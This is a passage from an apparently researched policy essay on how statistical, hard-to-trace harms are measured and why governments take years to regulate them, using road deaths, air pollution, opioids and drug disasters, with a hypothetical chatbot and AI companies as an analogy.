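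A relative risk is also an average, so it may not apply to a particular claimant. If all 300 of the chatbot's victims were among 2 million especially heavy users, 200 of whom would have died anyway, the relative risk in that group would be 2.5, and the chatbot would be the more likely explanation for each death. Li and colleagues warn that averages can hide a harmed subgroup in this way, but that searching for subgroups produces unreliable findings unless researchers design the analysis well. Evidence about the individual can also matter, such as a family history of heart disease or, in a lawsuit over a chatbot, the record of the conversations.

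In the late 1980s, the epidemiologists James Robins and Sander Greenland objected that the share formula counts cases that would not otherwise have happened in the period studied, but misses those that would have happened later in the same period. If a product made every one of 10,000 annual deaths happen a month early, there would be about 10,830 deaths in the first year, a relative risk of 1.08. The formula would attribute 8 percent of those deaths to the product, although it had hastened all of them. The excess is therefore a minimum for the number of people harmed, and a relative risk below 2 does not prove that the product probably played no part in a given death.

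One alternative is to make companies pay in proportion to the probability that they caused the harm. The chatbot company would pay about 3 percent of the damages in each of the 10,300 cases, which comes to the same total as full damages for 300 deaths. That would give it the right incentive to prevent them. But most of the money would go to families the company hadn't harmed, and each actual victim's family would get very little.

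### Useful doubt and false alarms

When a harm is hard to trace, the company that sells the product often has the best evidence of it and the strongest reason to play it down. Curfman and colleagues, who edited the journal that published the VIGOR trial of Vioxx, found that the paper had left out three heart attacks, all in the Vioxx group. At least two of its authors had known about them more than four months before publication. Leaving them out lowered the overall relative risk only from 5 to 4.25. The effect was larger among patients who did not need aspirin to protect their hearts, for whom the paper counted 9 heart attacks in the Vioxx group instead of 12, against 4 in the comparison group. The omission supported a misleading conclusion that the danger differed between these patients and those who did need aspirin. Berman (2021) uses Merck's internal emails to examine what its scientists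 knew about the risk while the company was marketing Vioxx aggressively.

The essay *What if AI systems are the forever chemicals of our time?* predicts something similar with AI. It notes that DuPont's toxicologists linked the industrial chemicals PFAS to enlarged livers in rats around 1961, and that the company suppressed the evidence of harm. AI companies likewise hold much of the information about how people use their products. They could also demand a level of certainty that is rarely possible when an effect is small and the outcome is common.

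The essay acknowledges that the analogy is imperfect, since a chemical stays the same while small changes to an AI model can alter its safety. These changes make harm even harder to detect. Vioxx was the same molecule throughout its five years on sale, but two or three years of records about a chatbot would cover several different models, and its maker could reply that the harmful one was no longer in use.

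But companies are sometimes right that the evidence is too weak. A regulator who checks 200 health outcomes for a harmless product, using the usual 5 percent threshold, should expect about five apparent harms and five apparent benefits by chance. Early estimates can also be very imprecise. After one year of British sales, Moslemzadeh and colleagues compared current and past users of Vioxx and estimated a relative risk of 0.51, with an interval from 0.06 to 4.33.

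Bendectin, a drug for morning sickness, probably did not cause the birth defects it was blamed for. McBride, who had been right about thalidomide, was among those who blamed it. Its manufacturer stopped selling it in 1983 because of lawsuits, although most studies had found no increase in defects and later ones agreed. From then until 2013, when the US Food and Drug Administration approved the same combination of ingredients again, American women had no approved drug for morning sickness.

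## Road deaths, air pollution and opioids: how long tolerance lasted and what ended it

Governments often take decades to act on a harm after researchers have traced its cause. Road crashes, air pollution and opioids have each killed hundreds of thousands of Americans, and in each case there was good evidence of the cause well before there were effective rules. Tolerance of these harms has ended at least partly, usually without a disaster to prompt the change. Among the main turning points, only Britain's Clean Air Act of 1956 was a quick response to a disaster.

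The delay runs from when the evidence became good enough to persuade a reasonable official to when a rule probably began to reduce deaths. Both dates are judgments. The first is usually earlier than the date when everyone agreed, and laws that only paid for research don't count toward the second.

### Roads

About 200,000 Americans died in motor accidents in the 1920s, and many city residents were furious. The historian Peter Norton describes their reaction in *Fighting Traffic* (2008). Cities held parades in memory of children killed by drivers, and newspapers treated the driver as the obvious culprit. In 1923, 42,000 people in Cincinnati signed a petition to require a device in every car limiting its speed to 25 miles per hour. Car dealers and motoring clubs campaigned against the idea, and voters rejected it.

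The industry also promoted the view that pedestrians were to blame. Motoring groups popularised the word "jaywalker" for people who crossed the street wherever they liked; "jay" was slang for an ignorant person from the country. Los Angeles restricted where pedestrians could cross in 1925, and its ordinance became a model for other cities. Norton's evidence for the campaign is good, but it is harder to say how many minds the campaign changed. The number of registered cars rose from about 8 million in 1920 to 23 million in 1929, so by the end of the decade many more voters were drivers.

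For the next thirty years, safety policy focused on teaching and policing road users and building better roads. This had some success, as deaths per 100 million miles driven fell from about 24 in 1921 to about 5 in 1960. But officials paid little attention to why crashes killed the people inside the car.

Hugh DeHaven, who had survived a plane crash in 1917, published a study in 1942 of people who had fallen 50 to 150 feet and lived. They had survived because something slowed them over a longer distance and spread the force across their bodies. DeHaven argued that designers could do the same for people in vehicles. A body that stops from speed *v* over a distance *d* has an average deceleration of *v*²/2*d*. In a crash at 30 miles per hour, a passenger without a seat belt keeps moving until hitting the dashboard, and may then stop within five centimetres, with an average deceleration of about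 180 times gravity. A belted passenger slows down with the car as its front crumples. If the passenger stops over half a metre, the average is about 18 times gravity, which most people can survive.

By 1956, there was good evidence about road deaths and a way to prevent some of them. Ford was selling seat belts and padded dashboards as optional extras, but no federal law required car makers to fit them. About 600,000 Americans died on the roads between 1950 and 1965. Belts and better interiors would probably have saved many of them, though not all.

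The law changed quickly once politicians took up the issue. Ralph Nader, then a little-known lawyer, published *Unsafe at Any Speed* in November 1965, when annual road deaths were almost 30 percent higher than in 1960. He argued that manufacturers knew how to build safer cars and had chosen not to. General Motors hired private detectives to investigate him, and in March 1966 the company's president apologised at a Senate hearing. Both houses of Congress passed the National Traffic and Motor Vehicle Safety Act with no votes against it, and President Johnson signed it that September. The first federal standards applied to cars built from January 1968.

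No particular crash prompted the act. James Q. Wilson thought such laws need a political entrepreneur, and Nader filled that role. The General Motors scandal probably had some of the same effect as a disaster, because it gave reporters a story with a date and a culprit. But the book's argument also relied on decades of crash research, and Congress could require a cheap remedy.

Many drivers did not wear the seat belts fitted in their cars. In 1967 the Volvo engineer Nils Bohlin published data from 28,000 Swedish crashes showing that his three-point belt greatly reduced injuries. The Australian state of Victoria required people to wear belts in 1970. New York became the first American state to do so in 1984, when only about one in seven American drivers wore a belt. About nine in ten do now. The United States had the same evidence and technology as Australia, so neither can explain why its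 first such law came fourteen years later.

The United States also began to collect much better data. In 1975 the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), which regulates vehicle safety, set up what is now the Fatality Analysis Reporting System. It covers every crash on a public road in which someone dies within 30 days, and records details such as the vehicles, the seating positions and whether people wore belts. Belts had been hard to evaluate because cautious people are more likely both to wear them and to have less severe crashes, but researchers could use the new data to account for this. In 1986 Leonard Evans of General Motors studied crashes in which a car carried a driver and a passenger and at least one of them died. To account for the severity of the crashes, Evans compared the ratio of driver deaths to passenger deaths when the driver wore a belt with the same ratio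 when the driver didn't, and estimated that belts cut a driver's risk of dying by about 42 percent.

In 2015, Charles Kahane, an analyst at NHTSA, combined estimates of this kind for seat belts, airbags, steering columns and other technologies. He calculated that they had saved about 613,000 lives in the United States between 1960 and 2012, more than half of them through seat belts. By his estimate, they saved about 27,600 people in 2012, when about 33,800 died, which means they prevented about 45 percent of the deaths that would otherwise have occurred.

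The total includes equipment that manufacturers fitted before the government required it, so not all of it is due to federal standards. The economist Sam Peltzman argued in 1975 that drivers in safer cars would take more risks and cancel out the benefit. Most later research has found that riskier driving offsets the benefit only partly, if at all. Even if Kahane's figure is considerably too high, the technologies would still have saved a great many people.

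American deaths have fallen further since then, though not steadily. Overdrive's *Traffic fatalities trend down in 2025* (2026) gives totals of 41,025 in 2023 and 39,254 in 2024. The estimate for 2025 in NHTSA's *Early Estimates of Motor Vehicle Traffic Fatalities and Fatality Rate by Sub-Categories* (2026) is 36,640, or 1.10 deaths per 100 million miles. The rate in 1966 was about 5.5, so five times as many people would have died in 2025 at the old rate. The National Safety Council's *Traffic Fatalities Down Slightly in First Half of 2026* puts deaths in the first six months of 2026 at 18,460, 2 percent fewer than a year earlier. (The council's totals run higher than the government's because it also counts people who die more than 30 days after a crash or whose crash was not on a public road.)

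That is still about 100 deaths a day, and other countries have shown that many of them are avoidable. In 1997 the Swedish parliament adopted Vision Zero, a policy that no one should die or suffer serious injury on the roads. Because people will make mistakes, the policy makes road and vehicle designers partly responsible for ensuring that those mistakes aren't fatal. Sweden put cable barriers down the middle of many rural roads, so that a driver who drifts out of lane hits a cable instead of an oncoming lorry. Swedish road deaths fell from 541 in 1997 to fewer than 250 a year recently, or about two per 100,000 people, compared with almost 11 per 100,000 in the United States. Americans drive more than Swedes, but that explains only part of the difference.

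*Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) uses the rise and fall of pedestrian collisions in Britain as an example of how a society adapts to a technology. It credits the fall to speed limits, safety campaigns and greater caution among pedestrians, and argues that adaptation usually takes deliberate effort. Such progress can reverse. American pedestrian deaths also fell for decades, then rose from about 4,100 in 2009 to more than 7,500 in 2022. The World Health Organization estimated 1.19 million road deaths worldwide in 2021, about nine in ten of them in low- and middle-income countries.

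### Smoke in Donora and London

Air pollution is a more direct test of how much a disaster matters, because the same coal smoke that shortened many lives a little each year could also kill thousands in a week when the weather trapped it over a city.

In late October 1948, smog settled over Donora, a Pennsylvania town with a steel mill and a zinc works. *The Donora Smog Revisited* (Jacobs, Burgess and Abbott, 2018) conservatively counts 20 deaths and another 5,900 people affected, 43 percent of the town. The disaster led to the first large epidemiological investigation of an environmental disaster in the United States. According to Smithsonian Magazine's *A Darkness in Donora*, many residents were outraged when the zinc works escaped blame. One local newspaper wrote that identifying the culprit took only "a pair of reasonably good eyes". The company later settled lawsuits without a finding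 of fault.

Donora is now famous as the place where American clean-air law began, but this textbook acute disaster did not change the law within months. President Truman called a national conference in 1950, which mostly recommended more research. As *Chemical Mixtures* explains, a 1955 act mainly paid for that research, and Congress did not authorise national limits on pollutants until 1970. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) issued the first six in 1971, over 22 years after the disaster. Donora may have contributed to the eventual law, but much else happened in between, including the growth of a large environmental movement.

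Londoners had known for generations that their fogs were dangerous. In *London Fogs* (1880), Rollo Russell used the city's weekly death records to argue that a fog that winter had killed large numbers of people. The historian Peter Thorsheim, in *The truth about London's killer fog*, describes reformers' repeated attempts to reduce the smoke as largely ineffective. Most homes were heated mainly with coal, so a minister who wanted to restrict it had to explain how people would keep warm.

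London's fog of December 1952 was much worse than usual. Cold, still air held smoke close to the ground for five days, and people burned more coal as the temperature dropped. According to Thorsheim, the government had just stopped rationing the cheapest and dirtiest grade of coal and had advertised it to the public. The Mayor of London's *70 years since the great London smog* gives the usual estimate of 4,000 extra deaths that month.

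The true total may be about three times as high. Deaths remained well above normal into the following spring, and the government blamed influenza. London had about 8,300 more deaths between 21 December and the end of February than in the same weeks a year earlier, and a reasonable estimate is that influenza caused only 1,000 to 1,400 of them. If pollution caused most of the rest, the total toll was around 12,000. In that case, most of the deaths were statistical even in one of the most famous disasters in British history.

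The government was reluctant to act because of the economic costs, according to HSJ, a magazine about the British health service. But political pressure led it to appoint the industrialist Hugh Beaver to lead an inquiry in July 1953, and Parliament passed the Clean Air Act three years later. The act let local councils declare areas where people could not burn ordinary coal, and gave households grants to convert their fireplaces.

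The new law worked slowly. History & Policy reports that Greater London did not finish its smoke control programme until 1980, and Greater Manchester until 1990. Smokeless fuel was in short supply, conversion was expensive, and some councils resisted so much that Parliament passed a second act in 1968 to deal with them. The Mayor of London's *Seventy years on from the Great Smog* (2022) gives an estimate that about 1,600 more Londoners would have died early each year without the act. If that is roughly right, the act prevented more early deaths every eight years than the smog caused, but its effect is hard to separate from that of gas and electricity, which were already replacing coal.

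The smog led Parliament to act when the ordinary death toll had not, so it is a good example of an acute disaster ending tolerance of a diffuse harm. Thorsheim points out, though, that people at the time largely overlooked the deaths from breathing polluted air all year round, which outnumbered those from the occasional bad fog by thousands. The 1956 act helped prevent these deaths too, because burning less coal also cleaned the air on ordinary days. A law that only told people to stay indoors during a severe smog would have prevented a repeat of 1952 but not most of the deaths from air pollution.

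### Fine particles

By the 1980s, rich countries had much less visible smoke, and many people thought the worst of the pollution was over. The air still contained fine particles less than 2.5 micrometres across (PM2.5), which are small enough to travel deep into the lungs. Most of the deaths they cause are from heart and lung disease, which kill so many people that no doctor could have noticed the extra deaths.

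Earlier research had compared death rates in cities with cleaner and dirtier air, but without data on individuals it could not rule out smoking as the explanation. In *An association between air pollution and mortality in six U.S. cities* (1993), usually called the Six Cities study, Douglas Dockery and colleagues recorded smoking and other risk factors for 8,111 adults, then followed them for 14 to 16 years while measuring the air in each city. Every year they sent each participant a postcard asking whether the person had died, according to Harvard Chan School's *Groundbreaking air pollution study marks 30 years* (2024).

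After adjusting for smoking and the other risk factors, the researchers found that people in Steubenville, Ohio, the most polluted city, died at 1.26 times the rate of people in Portage, Wisconsin, the least polluted (95 percent confidence interval 1.08 to 1.47). If pollution caused the whole difference, it was responsible for about 21 percent of deaths in Steubenville (7 to 32 percent across the confidence interval). The link was strongest for fine particles. Pollution was linked to deaths from lung cancer and from heart and lung disease, but not to deaths from all other causes combined, as one would expect if breathing polluted air caused the extra deaths.

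The design has a serious weakness. Although the study had thousands of participants, it compared only six levels of pollution, because everyone in a city breathed roughly the same air. If people in Steubenville also had worse medical care or more dangerous jobs in ways that the questionnaires missed, the result would be too high. Industries that relied on fossil fuels raised objections of this kind. But in 1995 a study using data on about 550,000 people whom the American Cancer Society had recruited also linked fine particles to higher death rates. In 2000 the Health Effects Institute, which the EPA and car makers fund jointly, published an independent reanalysis of the six-city data that produced almost the same estimate, 1.28.

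By then the EPA had already set its first annual limit on fine particles, in 1997, only four years after the Six Cities study appeared. There had been no new disaster like Donora. The Clean Air Act required the agency to review its limits every five years, and when it missed a deadline, the American Lung Association sued. In 1994 a judge ordered the agency to complete the review. The act also bars the agency from considering cost when it sets a limit for health, which must protect the public with "an adequate margin of safety". The law therefore obliged officials to consider the new evidence, and an advocacy group was willing to go to court to enforce it.

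Air pollution can stay above a legal limit for decades after the limit is set. The EPA did not name the areas that violated its 1997 standard until the end of 2004. They included the San Joaquin Valley, a large farming region in California. According to PolicyRisk's *Determination of Attainment by the Attainment Date and Clean Data Determination* (2026), the valley met the standard by the end of 2024, 27 years after the EPA set it and 31 years after the Six Cities study.

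By 2012 the EPA had reduced the annual limit from 15 micrograms per cubic metre to 12. The D.C. Circuit's opinion in *Commonwealth of Kentucky v. Environmental Protection Agency* (2026) describes what happened next. In 2020 the agency's scientific advisers could not agree on whether 12 was safe, and its head kept the limit. After the government changed, the agency added more recent research to its review, and the advisers unanimously recommended a lower limit. In 2024 the agency chose 9 micrograms, which was below the average of 11 in Portage, the cleanest of the six cities, during the original study. The EPA estimated that the change would prevent up to 4,500 early deaths in 2032 and produce up to $46 billion in net health benefits that year.

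In November 2025, under another new administration, the agency asked the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court, to strike down its own limit, arguing that it had exceeded its authority and should have considered costs. The court refused in June 2026. Harvard EELP's *D.C. Circuit Upholds EPA’s 2024 Fine Particulate Matter Standard* interprets the request as an attempt to remove the rule without the public process that the law requires for a new one.

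The agency also missed its February 2026 deadline for naming the areas that violate the limit. In July another federal court ordered it to name them by 6 February 2027, according to a press release from the Center for Biological Diversity, a campaign group (*Court Orders EPA to Implement National Soot Standard*, 2026). In October the agency announced which areas it intends to name, but maintained that the standard should not take effect (Jones, *PM2.5 violations after D.C. Circuit ruling*, 2026). Several states, led by the Kentucky Attorney General, have asked the Supreme Court to review the appeals court's decision. The limit was still in force in mid-November.

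In January 2026 the EPA made a separate change that may matter more over time. It stopped putting a dollar value on the health benefits of reducing fine particles. The agency's reason, quoted in Axios' *The fallout from EPA's pollution shift* (2026), was that its earlier figures gave the public "a false sense of precision". A spokesperson added that the agency still considers and values health effects it doesn't price, and it has promised to resume pricing them once it has better models. Resources for the Future's *How the US Environmental Protection Agency Got It Wrong About Monetizing Benefits* calls the change an attack on peer-reviewed methods the agency had used for decades.

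Uncertainty in the estimates is a reason to publish a range. Suppose a rule costs $200 million and prevents between 30 and 90 deaths each year. At $10 million per statistical life, the benefits are worth between $300 million and $900 million, so they exceed the cost even at the bottom of the range. If officials don't put a figure on the benefits, they see a $200 million cost next to a paragraph about health. Nobody can identify the people the rule would save, so an estimate of their number is nearly the only way to account for them in the decision.

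The Health Effects Institute's *State of Global Air* (2025) attributes 7.9 million deaths worldwide in 2023, about one in eight, to air pollution. India and China each had more than 2 million of these deaths. Outdoor fine particles account for 4.9 million of the total, over four times the number of people who die on the roads. That is about 13,400 deaths a day, more than the London smog probably caused in total. These figures come from statistical models and could be far off, but even half the 7.9 million estimate would be almost 4 million deaths in a year.

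### Opioids

Purdue Pharma launched OxyContin, a slow-release form of the opioid oxycodone, in 1996. Its label stated that slow absorption "is believed to reduce the abuse liability", although the company had no trials showing this. But people could crush the tablet and get the whole dose at once. Art Van Zee, a doctor in rural Virginia, reported in *The Promotion and Marketing of OxyContin* (2009) that sales rose from $48 million in 1996 to almost $1.1 billion in 2000. Purdue's sales force told doctors that addiction was very rare among patients in pain.

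Local doctors and prosecutors in Maine and the Appalachian states were warning of the problem by 2000. In 2001 the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) removed the claim about abuse from the label and added its strongest type of warning. Regulators therefore knew the problem was serious, but not how large it would become. Death certificates often named several drugs or none, and it was 2006 before federal researchers published a national analysis showing how quickly deaths from prescription painkillers had grown.

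Purdue meanwhile blamed the people who had become addicted. In a 2001 email that later came out in court, Richard Sackler, whose family owned the company, wrote that "we have to hammer on the abusers in every way possible". The car industry had blamed jaywalkers in much the same way. The approach may have worked for longer for Purdue because many people already saw addiction as a personal failing.

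In 2007 a company affiliated with Purdue pleaded guilty to misleading doctors and patients about the risk of addiction, and three executives pleaded guilty to lesser charges. Together they agreed to pay about $634 million, a little over half of OxyContin's revenue in 2000. Nobody went to prison, and the drug stayed on sale. Opioid prescriptions nationwide kept rising until 2012, when there were about 81 for every 100 people.

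Opioid deaths rose in three waves. Prescription painkillers caused most of the first. The second began in about 2010, when heroin deaths started to climb rapidly. The third began in about 2013 and came mostly from illegally made fentanyl, which is many times stronger than heroin. About 8,000 Americans died of opioid overdoses in 1999, 21,000 in 2010, 47,600 in 2017 and nearly 82,000 in 2022.

One attempt to curb the first wave of opioid deaths, from prescription painkillers, probably made the second wave, from heroin, worse. In 2010 Purdue replaced OxyContin with a version that was much harder to crush. In *Supply-Side Drug Policy in the Presence of Substitutes* (2018), Abby Alpert, David Powell and Rosalie Liccardo Pacula compared states where OxyContin misuse had been common with states where it had been rare. Heroin deaths had followed similar trends in both groups before the change, but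 afterwards they rose much faster in the states with more misuse. The obvious explanation is that people who were already addicted switched to heroin. Seat belts had no comparable problem, because wearing one doesn't lead drivers to switch to a more dangerous alternative.

Some rules did work quickly. Florida had become notorious for clinics that sold oxycodone to almost anyone who came in. In 2010 and 2011, the state restricted these clinics and banned most doctors from dispensing the strongest opioids from their offices. Deaths involving oxycodone fell by about half between 2010 and 2012, and overdose deaths from all drugs fell by about 17 percent. Total overdose deaths fell less partly because oxycodone was only one cause of overdoses, and partly because heroin deaths rose.

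National guidance followed in 2016, when the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention advised doctors to try other treatments first for chronic pain, start with the lowest effective dose, and avoid exceeding a stated daily amount without good reason. Prescribing had already been falling for four years, so the guidance can't have started the decline, though it may have sped it up. It also did some harm, because some doctors and insurers treated the advice as a strict limit and cut off patients who had taken high doses for years, which can cause severe withdrawal. The agency softened the thresholds in 2022.

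States and thousands of cities and counties sued opioid manufacturers, distributors and pharmacies, and the settlements total more than $50 billion, far more than the 2007 case brought in. The Supreme Court rejected one settlement with Purdue in 2024 because it would have protected the Sacklers from future lawsuits without the consent of everyone with a claim against them. In November 2025, a judge approved a replacement worth about $7.4 billion.

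The lawsuits also led a court to release government records of how many oxycodone and hydrocodone pills companies had shipped to each county and pharmacy between 2006 and 2012, about 76 billion in total. But most of the settlements came after 2020, when fentanyl was already causing the great majority of opioid deaths. The settlements can pay for treatment and may deter other companies, but they were too late to prevent the harm that the lawsuits were about.

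Opioid deaths fell to about 55,000 in 2024, roughly a third fewer than the year before. There are several explanations, and it isn't clear how much each contributed. Naloxone, a drug that reverses overdoses, became available without a prescription in 2023, and Congress made it easier for doctors to prescribe buprenorphine, which treats addiction. Many of the people at highest risk had already died. The fentanyl on sale also seems to have become weaker. The Drug Enforcement Administration found a potentially lethal dose in about five in ten of the fake pills it tested in 2024, compared with seven in ten the year before.

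Opioid deaths also fell in Canada in 2024, which is evidence against any explanation based only on American policy. A change in the fentanyl supply would affect both countries. But Canada also expanded access to naloxone and treatment, and both the supply change and these measures could have contributed. If weaker fentanyl is the main cause, deaths could rise again as soon as the supply recovers.

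### How long each response took

Most of the dates below could reasonably move by several years in either direction.

| Harm | Good evidence | Effective rule | Delay | What prompted the rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe car interiors, US | Mid-1950s | 1968 standards | About 12 years | Rising deaths, Nader's book, the General Motors scandal |
| Not wearing seat belts, US | 1967 | 1984, first state law | 17 years | Crash data, and pressure from federal regulators |
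| Coal smoke, London | 1880 | 1956 act | 76 years | The 1952 smog |
| Industrial air pollution, US | 1948 | 1970 act | 22 years | Donora in part, and the environmental movement |
| Fine particles, US | 1993 | 1997 limit | 4 years | The Six Cities study, a legal duty to review, a lawsuit |
| Prescription opioids, US | 2001 | 2010–11 in Florida, 2016 nationally | About 10 to 15 years | Death records, local pressure |
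| Illegal fentanyl, US | About 2014 | None clearly responsible | Unresolved | Deaths fell from 2023 for disputed reasons |

The delays support the claim that societies tolerate diffuse harms for a long time, but they don't show that the tolerance is permanent or that only a disaster can end it. London is the clearest case of a disaster changing the law, and even there the act came three and a half years after the smog. Donora was also an acute disaster, but the national limits came more than two decades later. The fastest response in the table was to fine particles, the hardest of these harms to see.

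That fast response depended on a law Congress had already passed. In 1993 the EPA had the power to limit fine particles and a duty to review new evidence, and outside groups could sue if it didn't. None of this was true of any federal agency in 1948. Opioids are a partial exception, because an agency also needs authority over what causes the deaths. The FDA had power over OxyContin's label and used it in 2001, but changing the label did not stop doctors from prescribing the drug.

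The availability of a remedy also seems to matter a great deal. Congress could require seat belts because car makers already sold them, and Parliament could restrict coal because people had other ways to heat their homes, though these were expensive and scarce. People addicted to OxyContin needed treatment, but most early measures only made the drug harder to get. This may be why the responses to opioids were much less successful than those to unsafe cars, although the law took about as long to arrive in both cases.

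A delay of 12 years could be reasonable if the remedy was expensive or the evidence was still in doubt, so we can't tell from this history alone whether the tolerance was out of proportion. Delay is difficult to defend for seat belts, which were cheap and which Victoria passed a law on 14 years before New York did. The current death tolls are also evidence of tolerance, since tens of thousands of Americans still die on the roads each year although Sweden has shown how to prevent many such deaths.

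These cases are also a biased sample. Historians can only date a response when somebody eventually measured the harm and a government acted on it. If other diffuse harms are still unmeasured, the typical delay is longer than the table suggests.

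## When a single disaster changes the law and when it does not

Parliament passed a clean-air law within four years of the London smog, but Congress took more than two decades after the Donora smog to set national limits. The London smog killed at least 200 times as many people, which may help explain the difference, but death tolls do not explain other cases. The accident at Three Mile Island killed nobody at the time and changed American nuclear regulation, while Covid-19 killed millions and has hardly changed the rules for laboratories. Political scientists have proposed three main explanations for such differences.

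### Solutions, events and attention

For *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984), John Kingdon interviewed people who worked on health and transport policy in Washington. He concluded that three "streams" run largely independently. In the problem stream, officials notice that something is wrong. In the policy stream, specialists work on proposals, often for years and sometimes for different purposes. The politics stream consists of elections, the public mood and pressure from organised interests. Major change becomes possible when all three come together in a policy window.

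Attention can shift to a new problem in days, but a workable proposal takes much longer. *Multiple streams analysis* (Cairney and Zahariadis, 2016) explains that advocates therefore usually have to prepare a solution before anyone is interested in the problem. They revise it until it is technically feasible, affordable, and acceptable to specialists, voters and politicians, then wait for attention to shift. Kingdon's account predicts that most opportunities to change policy will pass unused, and that a disaster with no proposal waiting will rarely produce a major law. Kingdon also thought that disasters seldom bring about change on their own and mostly draw attention to a problem "already in the back of people's minds".

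Thomas Birkland, who gave focusing events their usual definition, compared earthquakes, hurricanes, oil spills and nuclear accidents in *After Disaster* (1997) to find out which ones drew official attention. The *Exxon Valdez* spill of 1989 covered Alaskan birds and beaches in oil, and the public anger ended a fourteen-year deadlock in Congress over oil-spill law. Three Mile Island did no visible damage, and people already disagreed sharply about nuclear power, so Birkland judged the accident's results less concrete.

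Birkland originally thought that a disaster narrowed the debate by clarifying what had gone wrong. *Focusing Events, Ambiguity, and Time* (Birkland 2019) largely abandons that view. After two students killed 13 people at Columbine High School in 1999, people blamed guns, video games, lax parents and a lack of money for schools. Congress responded mainly with harsher penalties for school shooters and more money for school security and violence prevention, both clearly within its power. The revised theory predicts that a disaster will prompt a burst of proposals and that few will survive. Those that survive may depend more on what a legislature can easily pass than on what caused the deaths.

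The economist Anthony Downs (1972), in *Up and Down with Ecology*, described five stages of public attention to a problem. At first, only specialists worry about it. Then a dramatic event alarms the public, and people are confident that the government can fix the problem quickly. They gradually learn what a solution would require, often of themselves. They become discouraged or bored, and another problem takes over. In the last stage, the problem gets only occasional attention, but the agencies and programmes that the government created during the alarm usually survive. Downs expected this cycle mainly for problems that hurt a minority, usually under 15 percent of the population, and whose causes benefit a majority or a powerful group. If he is right, a reform has its best chance of passing before people learn what it requires of them, and it will usually last.

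*In Search of the Issue-Attention Cycle* (Peters and Hogwood, 1985) tested this with 2,071 changes to American federal organisations between 1933 and 1982, including new agencies, replacements and closures. Almost every policy area had a clear peak decade. In the five areas with a before-and-after comparison, activity was on average 66 percent higher after the peak than before it. Welfare rose from about 9 changes a decade to 25, but transport rose only from about 20 to 22. Reorganisations are a crude measure of policy, since a new bureau may achieve nothing, but the result supports Downs's claim that a period of alarm has lasting effects.

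None of this explains why policy usually stays the same for so long. Brookings' *From agenda setting to policy adoption* (2026) identifies this as a difficulty for Kingdon and describes Frank Baumgartner and Bryan Jones's 1993 answer. A small group often has a "policy monopoly", controlling both how people understand an issue and which institutions deal with it. Policy then changes rapidly when the monopoly breaks down.

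### Two American drug laws

In 1937 the S.E. Massengill Company of Tennessee wanted to sell sulfanilamide, a new drug for bacterial infections, as a liquid. Its chemist dissolved the drug in diethylene glycol, a poison normally used as antifreeze, and added raspberry flavouring. The company tested the taste, appearance and smell of "Elixir Sulfanilamide" but did not test whether it was toxic, and the law did not require it to. *Taste of Raspberries, Taste of Death* (Ballentine, 1981) reports that the elixir killed more than 100 people in 15 states, many of them children with sore throats.

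Almost the entire field staff of the FDA went looking for the remaining bottles. They recovered all but about six of the 240 gallons. At the same death rate, the recovered gallons would have killed around 4,000 people. The agency could seize the product only because the word "elixir" implied that it contained alcohol, which it didn't. If Massengill had called it a "solution", the FDA would have had no authority to recover it.

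A bill to replace the drug law of 1906 had been stuck in Congress for five years. According to the FDA's *Part II*, a history of the 1938 act, the public outcry strengthened the bill and pushed it through. President Roosevelt signed it in June 1938, about eight months after the first reports of deaths. The new law required companies to show the FDA that a new drug was safe before selling it.

The FDA's commissioner, Walter Campbell, pointed out at the time that other drugs had been killing people for years. Dinitrophenol, a weight-loss drug, caused deaths and blindness, and cinchophen, a rheumatism remedy, destroyed patients' livers. The bill that might have prevented these scattered deaths did not pass while they were happening, but it passed within months of the elixir deaths. The comparison is fairly good because the country, the agency and the bill were the same, but it doesn't prove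 that the elixir deaths were necessary for the bill to pass. Ballentine reports that Congress had settled most of the arguments about the bill by 1937, so it might have passed a year or two later anyway.

Thalidomide had a stranger effect. Senator Estes Kefauver had been investigating the drug industry since 1959, mostly because of its prices, and by the summer of 1962 his bill was in trouble. That July, the *Washington Post* reported that an FDA reviewer, Frances Kelsey, had kept thalidomide off the American market. President Kennedy signed the Drug Amendments less than three months later. Their best-known provision required companies to prove that their drugs worked. But nobody had complained that thalidomide failed to work, and the 1938 act had already allowed Kelsey to block it as unsafe. (The amendments also tightened the rules on experimental drugs, which was more relevant, since the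 company that hoped to sell thalidomide had given samples to over a thousand American doctors.)

The thalidomide disaster happened almost entirely abroad, but it led to a law in the United States, which had mostly avoided it, and much of that law dealt with a different problem. Kingdon's theory can explain this fairly easily, because Kefauver had a proposal ready and thalidomide drew the attention it needed.

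### Reactors and the ozone layer

After the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in March 1979, about 140,000 people left the surrounding area. President Carter appointed a commission, and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission changed how it regulated operator training, control rooms and emergency planning. By December the industry had set up its own inspection body, the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations. Other governments studied the accident and revised some procedures, but did not negotiate a treaty. The radiation had not crossed a border, and American regulators could fix most of what had gone wrong.

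Slovic used the Three Mile Island accident as his main example of a small event with enormous consequences. But Birkland's 2019 paper cites Baumgartner and Jones's finding that the officials and congressmen who promoted nuclear power had lost control of it by 1974, five years before the accident. The industry even cited the accident as proof that its backup systems worked. The accident therefore explains the reforms in training and emergency planning better than it explains the industry's decline.

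The reactor at Chernobyl exploded on 26 April 1986, and the Soviet government admitted it only after workers at a Swedish nuclear plant detected the radiation two days later. By the end of September, governments had adopted two conventions. The first requires a country to tell others about an accident if dangerous radiation could cross its borders, and the second covers emergency help. Governments negotiated both through the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), whose members already included the Soviet Union and its rivals. The diplomats could start from voluntary guidelines that the agency had published on both subjects in 1984 and 1985.

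The conventions came quickly partly because they were narrow. Neither set safety standards for reactors, and a treaty on reactor safety did not follow until 1994. The 2011 Fukushima accident received the same maximum rating as Chernobyl on the international scale, but the IAEA responded only with a non-binding action plan. A competent agency is therefore not enough to produce binding law after a disaster. Much of Fukushima's fallout blew over the Pacific, and governments had already agreed how to warn each other.

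The ozone layer is a more hopeful case, because governments acted even though the harm was very diffuse. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), which manufacturers used in refrigerators and spray cans, could destroy the ozone that protects people from ultraviolet radiation. The main danger to people was a rise in skin cancer, which was already common. The United States banned most CFC sprays in 1978, but the industry resisted wider limits. In May 1985 British scientists reported that a large part of the ozone over Antarctica was disappearing every spring. This "hole" had no known victims, but it gave an invisible process a location and a shape that newspapers could print. In September 1987 governments signed the Montreal Protocol, which limited CFCs.

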